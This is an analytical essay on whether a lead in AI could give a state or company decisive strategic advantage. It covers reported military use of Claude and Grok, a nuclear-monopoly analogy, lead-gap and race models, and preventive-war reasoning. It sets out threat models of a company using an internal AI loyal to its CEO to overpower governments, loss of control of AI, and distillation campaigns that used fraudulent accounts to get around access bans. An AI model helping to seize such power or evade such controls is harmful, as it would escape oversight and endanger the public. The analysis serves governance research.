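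Gupta and Reddie also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find and target the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. The hard part of such a project is collecting and labelling the right pictures. A better general-purpose model doesn't provide pictures that haven't been taken, and a small model trained on good pictures may work well enough.

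These cases are good evidence that an army can get useful AI without a frontier developer, but weaker evidence that it could withstand one, because the systems recognise things that people already know how to recognise. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on weapons that nobody has invented yet, and a cheap target-recognition model may be no help against those. Gupta and Reddie wrote about export controls, so they didn't need to settle that question, but their evidence makes it harder to argue that a lead in general-purpose models carries over to every military task.

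Methods that work in one war also spread to other armies. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang report in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge and that AI capabilities tested in battle are spreading. If a state's advantage depends on a method its rivals can watch in use, that advantage probably won't last long.

### Adoption, data and factories

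Some researchers expect a country's ability to use AI widely to matter more than having the best model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread general-purpose technologies through their economies. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States had more engineers who could put machines to work in ordinary factories, and it became the leading industrial power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Ding and the governance researcher Allan Dafoe also doubt that states will quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance.

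Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about economies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and expect the later stages to take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. But the essay explicitly excludes military AI, so it supports the sceptics only by analogy.

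On this view, a lead in models decides little unless the leader also has the data, trained people and factories to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Suppose state A's better AI makes each of its drones twice as likely to hit its target. If state B makes three times as many drones, B still hits more targets.

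Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would remove these obstacles by designing the factories and running the robots in them. His argument is coherent, but it depends on robotics as well as AI research, and existing factories would have to build the first robots. Hacking is the main exception, because an attacker can use a new method without changing the rest of the economy.

The American military's experience gives the advocates some support, since armed forces can adopt software faster than the history of electricity suggests. Unnamed sources told the Washington Post that the Claude model, combined with a targeting platform, had become widely used within about a year, and much of the US military was using it every day (News, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran*, 2026). But adding an AI model to software that officers already have is much easier than building a new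 kind of weapon, and the war in which they used it has not gone as quickly as planned.

### Frontier models in American operations in 2026

The United States reportedly used Claude, a frontier model, in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had access to Claude through the data company Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Straits Times' *US used Anthropic’s AI model Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*. Business Today's *US used Anthropic’s Claude AI in mission to capture Nicolás Maduro* noted that nobody had publicly disclosed what the model did, so we can't tell whether the raid, which succeeded, would have failed without it.

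Much more is known about the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February. Their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor. The American military planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. A News, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven with Claude proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates, ranked them by importance and helped assess the results of strikes.

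The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Guardian, reports that the Palantir system also recommended weapons and evaluated the legal grounds for a strike. The model's reported role was therefore analysis and planning, and none of these reports describes it controlling weapons.

In June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated under oath that Maven's AI workflows had enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. He also praised the efficiency that a second model, a government version of xAI's Grok, had made possible, according to *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026).

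The statement calls for some caution, because the government submitted it to defend xAI's data centre against a lawsuit over gas turbines and so had a reason to present Grok as essential. It is also unclear how much of the planning Grok did. According to The Straits Times' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Maven originally ran on Claude, and the government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war.

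The Pentagon was changing suppliers because the government had ended its contracts with Anthropic just before the war, after the company refused to allow fully automated strikes or mass surveillance of Americans. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that military commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the government would have used its powers to keep the model if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it. But the Pentagon could turn to Google, OpenAI and xAI for replacements. This suggests that several American developers had the useful capability, not just one, although nobody has published a comparison of how well the models performed.

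The strikes did not settle the war. Israeli missiles killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start, but his son now leads the country. In late November, almost nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and keeping most oil tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, reportedly told Washington in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

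Judged by the four conditions, the American lead in AI planning fell short mainly because it didn't affect what would settle the war. The United States could find and hit targets faster than before, but Iran didn't need to match that speed. Iran could keep the war going as long as it had enough weapons to make the strait dangerous, and threatening ships costs far less than protecting all of them. Iran did this with no known nuclear weapons and no frontier AI developer. A conflict with China, which has both, would be harder for the United States.

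A planning system that works through old information faster will also produce mistakes faster unless people have time to check it. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites media reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released the findings of its own investigation.

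Iran's side also had some access to American AI. Anthropic disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. The attempt may not have succeeded, but it shows why a country's lead in building AI systems can be larger than its lead in using them.

The war is good evidence against the idea that striking faster and on a larger scale is enough to win. It doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's stronger claim, which is about systems far more capable than the ones in Maven. It also doesn't show how much AI contributed, because the United States would have had by far the stronger forces even without AI.

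### The American nuclear monopoly

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its holders complete dominance over everyone else, a situation unseen since the start of the atomic era. That period is therefore a fair historical check on his claim. The United States used two atomic bombs in August 1945 and remained the only state with such weapons until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

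Its monopoly on atomic bombs brought the United States few of the political results it wanted from the Soviet Union. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet government rejected. Communist governments took control across Eastern Europe, including in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Soviet forces blocked the land routes to West Berlin. Although the Soviet Union still had no bomb, the blockade lasted almost a year, and the United States and its allies had to supply the city by air.

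Other results may show that the monopoly mattered. Japan surrendered within days of the bombings, although historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed compared with the Soviet declaration of war. American bombs may also have discouraged the Soviet Union from shooting at the airlift or attacking Western Europe. It is hard to know why an attack didn't happen, but even if the bombs prevented one, that is a much smaller achievement than imposing an outcome.

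The monopoly failed two of the four conditions. The United States built up its arsenal slowly, with only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. The Soviet Union also had an offset that required no defence against atomic weapons. American planners feared that its large army could overrun much of Western Europe before the bombs had much effect.

The American government also chose not to use its advantage. Under the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, the leader could stop every other AI programme by threat or attack. The United States could have tried this with the Soviet bomb programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* recalls that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. The government didn't adopt the idea. Another government might have, so this restraint is a poor guide to what a different leader would do with a similar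 advantage.

Superintelligence could be more decisive than the bomb because a bomb can only destroy or threaten, while a superintelligence might also spy, persuade, build defences and sabotage a rival's research without killing anyone. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore strong evidence that having a terrible weapon first doesn't bring political control, but weaker evidence about a technology that improves many kinds of power at once.

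Aschenbrenner draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear age, proposing that the United States use its lead to set safety rules for the world, as it did when it offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons. But the timing doesn't support the idea that a monopoly made that bargain possible. The Baruch Plan failed while the United States was the only nuclear power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union, opened for signature in 1968, when five states had tested nuclear weapons.

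### Combining the four judgements

An analyst can estimate the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the four probabilities. If each is 50%, the chance that all four conditions hold is about 6%. Writers who find every step of an argument for dominance plausible can easily overlook how quickly the combined probability falls.

Multiplying four separate estimates can also produce a number that is too low, because the conditions tend to hold or fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of an explosive acceleration in AI research, in which case each condition has an 80% chance of holding. Otherwise, each has a 30% chance. The average for each condition is 40%, and multiplying four such averages gives 2.6%. The correct calculation handles the two cases separately:

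0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8 × 0.3⁴ = 8.8%

The correct answer is more than three times as high. About 93% of it comes from the case in which AI research accelerates explosively, which has only a one in five chance of happening. So people who agree about Iran, Ukraine and the Berlin airlift can still disagree widely about decisive strategic advantage if they disagree about how quickly a leader could widen its lead.

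## Estimating how long a lead will last

How long a lead lasts depends on how fast the leader improves and how fast its followers catch up. A simple equation, meant only as an illustration, combines the two:

dG/dt = g − kG

The leader gains g index points a year and the follower gains kG, where G is the gap between them in points and k is the rate at which the follower closes it. The follower therefore improves faster the further behind it is, as one would expect of a developer that learns mostly from the leader. The gap stops changing when both gain points at the same speed, at G = g/k.

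| Leader's progress (g) | Closing rate (k) | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 3 | 5 | 4 months |
| 30 points a year | 3 | 10 | 4 months |
| 15 points a year | 1.5 | 10 | 8 months |

If the leader doubles its speed, the gap in points doubles but the lag stays at four months. If the follower's closing rate halves, the gap in points also doubles, and the lag rises to eight months. So an analyst who sees only that the gap has grown from 5 to 10 points can't tell whether the follower now needs longer to catch up.

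Once the gap has settled, the lag is 12/k months, so a measured lag gives an estimate of k. The Chinese lag of about six months in late 2026 implies a k of about 2. At that value of k, any lead beyond the usual gap halves about every four months. If a new model puts its developer 10 points further ahead than usual, about 5 of those points are left after four months and just over one after a year.

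The weakest assumption here is that followers can always speed up when the leader does. They may not have enough chips. Suppose a follower can't gain more than 20 points a year, and the leader starts gaining 30. Each year, the gap then grows by 10 points and the lag by four months. A lead is more likely to keep growing if followers lack compute than if they only lack knowledge, which they can copy.

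### What four months are worth

Suppose the length of the tasks that frontier systems can complete doubles every four months. A follower four months behind can then do tasks half as long as the leader's. If the length doubles every month instead, a four-month lag covers four doublings, and the leader's tasks are 16 times as long. When the follower's system can do one day of work unaided, the leader's can do two days in the first case and 16 days, or more than three working weeks, in the second.

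The leader still has only four months to use this advantage, which again favours cyberattacks over weapons that somebody has to build.

### Compute and the money to buy it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (millions) | 90% range | Share of the five |
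|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The Herfindahl index of these shares is 0.22, equivalent to 4.5 contenders with equal shares. With compute spread this evenly, it would be surprising if one of the five pulled far ahead through compute alone.

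The difference between countries is much larger. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggling added 660,000 H100-equivalents to the Chinese total through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. By the central estimate, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute, and the whole country had about 2 million H100-equivalents, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

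Revenue helps to keep the difference in place, because a developer with a better model attracts more customers and can buy more compute for the next one. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. (Customers also use up compute. About half of OpenAI's went to serving them in 2025, and that half wasn't available for research.)

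A developer that falls behind may rent its chips to a rival. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic all of one data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another for up to $15 billion a year.

The leading companies can't outgrow everyone else forever. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the chip industry.

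How all this affects the lag depends on who gets the compute. More compute for the leader mainly raises g, while a shortage among followers lowers k. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively guesses that the compute gap between the two countries had not changed much by April 2026, and that the capability gap had stayed similar as a result. It considers the gap unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has said that it may be widening.

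### When AI speeds up AI research

If a leader's systems help to build their successors, g itself can grow. Suppose it doubles every year while k stays at 3. The gap in points then also doubles every year, even though the lag is slightly shorter than before, at 3.6 months. (If g grows at a continuous rate a, the gap tends towards g/(k + a) and the lag towards ln(1 + a/k)/a years. Doubling every year means that a is 0.69.)

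Cotra (2026) warns in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a lead of a few months could come to mean a much larger gap in capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, so their systems are fairly interchangeable. But if AI becomes as good as people at AI research and greatly accelerates it, a company a few months ahead at that point could soon have systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Ordinary institutions and rival AI systems might then be unable to defend against them.

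Cotra describes two ways this company could threaten a state. It could sell its AI to the government, whose army and police would come to depend on it for protection against equally advanced AI. If the company had trained the system to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be relying on someone else's agents. Alternatively, the company could keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military. Cotra thinks the second course is plausible if progress is fast enough, but doesn't claim it is likely.

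At present, a government could stop a company from doing either. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and a state can order a data centre on its territory to cut them off. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. This is good evidence that a leading company still obeys its government, but in this case officials knew about the models. A company that used a much better system only internally might be stronger than the government realised.

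Cotra therefore proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking that they do both. She is less keen on trying to keep several companies at a similar level of capability, because a close race would leave each of them less time to make its systems safe.

Keeping a model internal also slows followers, because they can't learn from its outputs. Governments may encourage this without meaning to. Axios suggests that after the June controls, American developers may hesitate to show their most capable models for fear of further intervention.

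### Is the acceleration feeding itself?

AI can speed up research without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough that the next improvement comes sooner, even without extra compute or staff.

AI is certainly doing more of the work in AI research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The capability index may also have risen 13 points in about half a year, when 7 would have been normal. But the first figure measures only how much AI the researchers use, and they may get less from each additional dollar of it. The faster rise in the index could have other causes, above all compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so progress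 might have accelerated even if AI had done none of the research.

Experiments may limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Epoch AI notes that most of the compute AI developers use goes to experiments, such as testing whether a new method still works on a larger scale. If AI did half of all research work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. In April, Epoch AI described AI's benefit to research as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

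People also have to reorganise their work around AI. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding discusses an OpenAI project in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing the conditions in which the agents worked. Ding takes this as a sign that large organisations will adapt slowly. The project can equally support the opposite view, since three people did get a working product this way.

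The evidence from 2026 shows AI taking over parts of AI research, but it doesn't show the process sustaining itself. Better evidence of that would be progress that keeps accelerating while compute growth slows.

### Cheaper training, published methods, staff and theft

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls as developers find better methods. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, an earlier model of the same kind, although the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

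The falling compute needed to reach a given capability probably can't explain on its own why Chinese developers are so close. If that requirement fell by two-thirds every year, for example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's model 25 months later. For the follower to match it in six months, the compute needed would have to fall 100-fold every year. Part of the explanation may be that followers are less far behind in the compute they use for training than in their total budgets. The leader can also use more efficient methods to train a still better model.

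Followers catch up much faster if they can copy a method instead of discovering it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1, which had shown that it could be done. But a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still have to train a model with it. If training takes three months, the follower will lag by at least three months.

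Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them, but this doesn't necessarily help followers, because the leaders pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It adds that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Stealing a model's weights would immediately close the gap for anyone with the chips to run the model. Weights are files, and they can leak. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. But a thief who gets only the weights has none of the leader's data or unfinished research. In the gap model with k at 2, half of the usual gap returns four months after a theft. To stay level, the follower would have to steal every new model or learn to improve the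 one it has.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most controversial way to catch up. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. The smaller the copy, the worse it performs. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the original scored 79.8%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

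In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China. They allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and signs in the infrastructure they used, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

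The accusations differ greatly in scale. Epoch AI thinks that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. If the other exchanges were equally long, the totals would be as follows:

| Developer | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1 billion |

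MiniMax and Moonshot would have had far more than the 4 billion tokens used to distil DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek would have had less, so the exchanges in this accusation probably explain little of its progress. (They may have been worth more than their number suggests, because DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade answers, which it could use to train a model by trial and error.)

None of the three companies had answered publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. China's Ministry of Commerce later responded to American officials' claim that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had done this and said that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

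In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of distillation, calling the campaign the largest known against it. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the article appeared. On 8 September, several American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry called this accusation groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on it.

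The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method, but neither point rebuts the charge that companies used false accounts to get around a ban. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy for training their own models on other people's work without permission. This may weaken the developers' moral case, but it doesn't affect how much distillation shortens the lag.

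EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the accusations don't measure how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to distillation. The best available estimate is a tentative one from Epoch AI, that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Distillation works best for narrow skills. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model also needs large-scale training by trial and error, for which the follower needs its own compute.

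### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026) describes two possible outcomes of US-China competition in AI. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting AI faster. Anthropic says the first outcome may be possible if the United States and its allies stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and distillation.

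Anthropic has an interest in this forecast because it competes with Chinese developers for customers, and the measures it recommends would make their models worse. Its argument still deserves an answer because other sources support parts of it. If a third of China's compute is smuggled, ending the smuggling would hurt Chinese developers. Executives at Chinese AI companies have also named the shortage of chips as a main constraint.

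The projected lead of 12 to 24 months is much longer than the present one. For the lag to settle in that range in the gap model, k would have to be between 1 and 0.5, which means followers would close the gap at a half to a quarter of today's rate. The lead would also take time to grow. If the lag is six months in December 2026, it can reach 12 months by December 2028 only if Chinese developers progress at three quarters of the American speed on average. For it to reach 24 months by then, they would have to average a quarter of the American speed. For it to reach 24 months by June 2028, they would have to make no progress after December 2026.

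The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if the policies work. It also matches ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't follow the Americans' work. The upper end looks very unlikely by 2028, unless American progress accelerates so much that Chinese developers, short of compute, can't keep up.

Governments also probably cannot close off these routes as thoroughly as the forecast requires. Anthropic, writing about distillation, describes resellers that replace banned accounts with new ones. Other companies build on American models openly. According to Axios, the Japanese company Sakana AI sells a system that switches between publicly available models, and claims the system matches Claude Mythos.

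Ding mainly objects to the deadline. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and says a state could field a new military capability within weeks. Ding points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier predicted AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. Ding's research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies found that adoption was slow, and that armed forces took decades to adapt to electricity. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster, because its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

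This history is a strong argument against expecting a lead in models to change the military balance within weeks. It is weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, and Ding says little about the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Policy depends heavily on that timing, because a 12-month lead in 2028 could justify large sacrifices if the decisive years are the next two. But if they are ten or more years away, the lead may be gone by then, and Ding warns that the restrictions used to obtain it could have pushed China into building its own advanced chip industry.

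## Working out how a lead changes arms races and the risk of war

A lead in AI gives its holder time to be careful, but it can give a rival a reason to attack before the lead grows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns of three dangers in a race: a rival may overtake the leader, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI that wins. Two simple models, one of the race and one of the decision to attack, show how these dangers depend on the size of the lead.

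### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

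A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The follower therefore holds back if

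s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing, which is s = Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 produces a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.4 produces a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance.

Both teams would do better if they could agree not to cut back on safety. With a lead of 0.1, they undercut each other a little at a time until the leader's safety is 0.2 and the follower's is 0.1. The expected value of the race is then 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower, compared with 1 and 0.5 if both had kept every precaution.

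A lead of 1 in this model equals the speed a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Suppose this would save a developer ten months. The American lead over China of about six months is then 0.6, enough for full safety at an enmity of 0.5. But the formula uses the gap between the first and second teams, whatever their countries. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were about 1.6 months apart in September, a lead of 0.16, which allows a safety level of only 0.32. At an enmity of 0.2, which may be fairer for two companies under the same government, the safety level would be 0.8. A long American lead over China therefore does little to make developers more cautious if two American developers are almost level.

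### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before any team's capability is settled. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means skill matters much more than risk-taking. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
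|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The table shows the chance of disaster, which rises with enmity and usually with the number of teams. But more teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the risks and are less likely to win against more entrants. If μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

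The more surprising finding is that the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Teams that know everyone's capability take large risks when they see that the race is close. Whether knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own depends on enmity and on μ. Taken literally, the result is an argument against publishing rankings of AI models.

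### Where real developers differ from the model

In the model, the race ends when someone wins, but the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times in little more than two years. A developer that expects another chance in two months has less reason to take risks with its current release, but it also can never stop competing.

The race model is also too pessimistic in assuming that precautions always slow a developer down. Testing can delay a release, but an AI system that ignores its instructions is hard to sell, so some safety work pays for itself.

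Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, although a follower's system might cause one too. It also assumes that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may determine the outcome.

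Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, which leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Such teams may exist. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

The model differs from reality in too many ways for its percentages to serve as forecasts for real developers. The claim that close and hostile races are more dangerous is more robust, because it doesn't depend on the exact numbers. For relations between states, the model's most important omission is the option to attack the leader, since a follower can only speed up.

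### When a rival would rather fight now

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have explained why states may fail to reach it. If one state is about to become much stronger, it can promise to treat the other well, but both know it will later be strong enough to break the promise. This is called a commitment problem, and Patell and Guest cite Powell for the point that it can lead to war even when both states have complete information.

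Suppose states A and B are disputing something worth 100 points, and A is pulling ahead in AI. B has a 45% chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 20 points in a war, whoever won. Fighting now is therefore worth 45 − 20 = 25 points to B. Assume that if B waits, the two later divide the stake in proportion to their chances of winning.

| B's chance of prevailing later | Value to B of waiting | Value to B of war now | B's choice |
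|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 25 | War |
| 35% | 35 | 25 | Wait |

B fights if it expects its chance of prevailing to fall by more percentage points than the 20 points it would lose from war itself. It would therefore fight if it expected its chance to fall from 45% to 10%, but not if it expected a fall to 35%. This result assumes that A will not later offer B the least it would accept. If A offered only what B could then get by fighting, which is 35 − 20 = 15 points, B would fight now even if it expected its chance to fall only to 35%.

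A has good reason to settle with B, because war would leave A with 55 − 20 = 35 points, whereas a settlement that gave B 25 would leave A with 75. If B expects its chance of winning to fall to 10%, it needs at least 15 points more than its future strength would get it. A promise of 15 points later isn't enough, for the reason Fearon and Powell give. A has to hand over something now that it can't easily take back, such as territory, or keep B from becoming so weak. If A shared enough technology to keep B's later chance at 30%, B would prefer to wait and wouldn't need to trust A.

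However, the same technology would shrink A's lead, and in the racing model a smaller lead means less safety. Suppose a lead of 0.1 would reduce B's later chance to 35% and a lead of 0.4 to 10%. With the small lead there is no war, but A's AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. With the large lead that chance falls to 20%, but B attacks before A can finish. An analyst who uses only the racing model will recommend the largest possible lead and may overlook the risk of war, while one who uses only the war model will recommend no lead and may overlook the risk of an AI disaster.

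### How likely a preventive attack is

Twenty points is probably much too low an estimate of the damage from a war between the United States and China. If a nuclear war did 60 points of damage to B, fighting now would be worth 45 − 60 = −15, and B would prefer to wait even if it expected to end up with nothing. But leaders who believe their country's survival is at stake may accept losses that they would never accept over a trade dispute.

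*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and bombing its data centres could start a nuclear war. The paper argues that it is hard to imagine either country taking that risk over an activity that looks harmless.

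States have started preventive wars before when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. The United States also risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. According to the paper, a state would be most likely to take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself explosively. Taiwan's role in making advanced chips adds to the danger, because China and the United States already dispute the island's status.

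Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end and a RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. The doubters seem to have the better case for now, since no government has yet seen a rival's AI do anything that threatens its survival, but one convincing demonstration could quickly change that.

### Gradual and abrupt progress

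How fast a lead turns into power can matter as much as how large it is. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe two extreme cases in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. In the gradual case, AI improves smoothly as a country puts more resources into it. In the abrupt case, a small increase in resources brings a sudden jump in capability. They then imagine two nations, one of them permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the follower can attack the leader's AI or wait.

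If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the follower loses by attacking and can tolerate the results of waiting. If AI quickly becomes decisive, attacking may harm the follower less than waiting would. The leader wants to keep its lead either way, because AI has many uses besides war.

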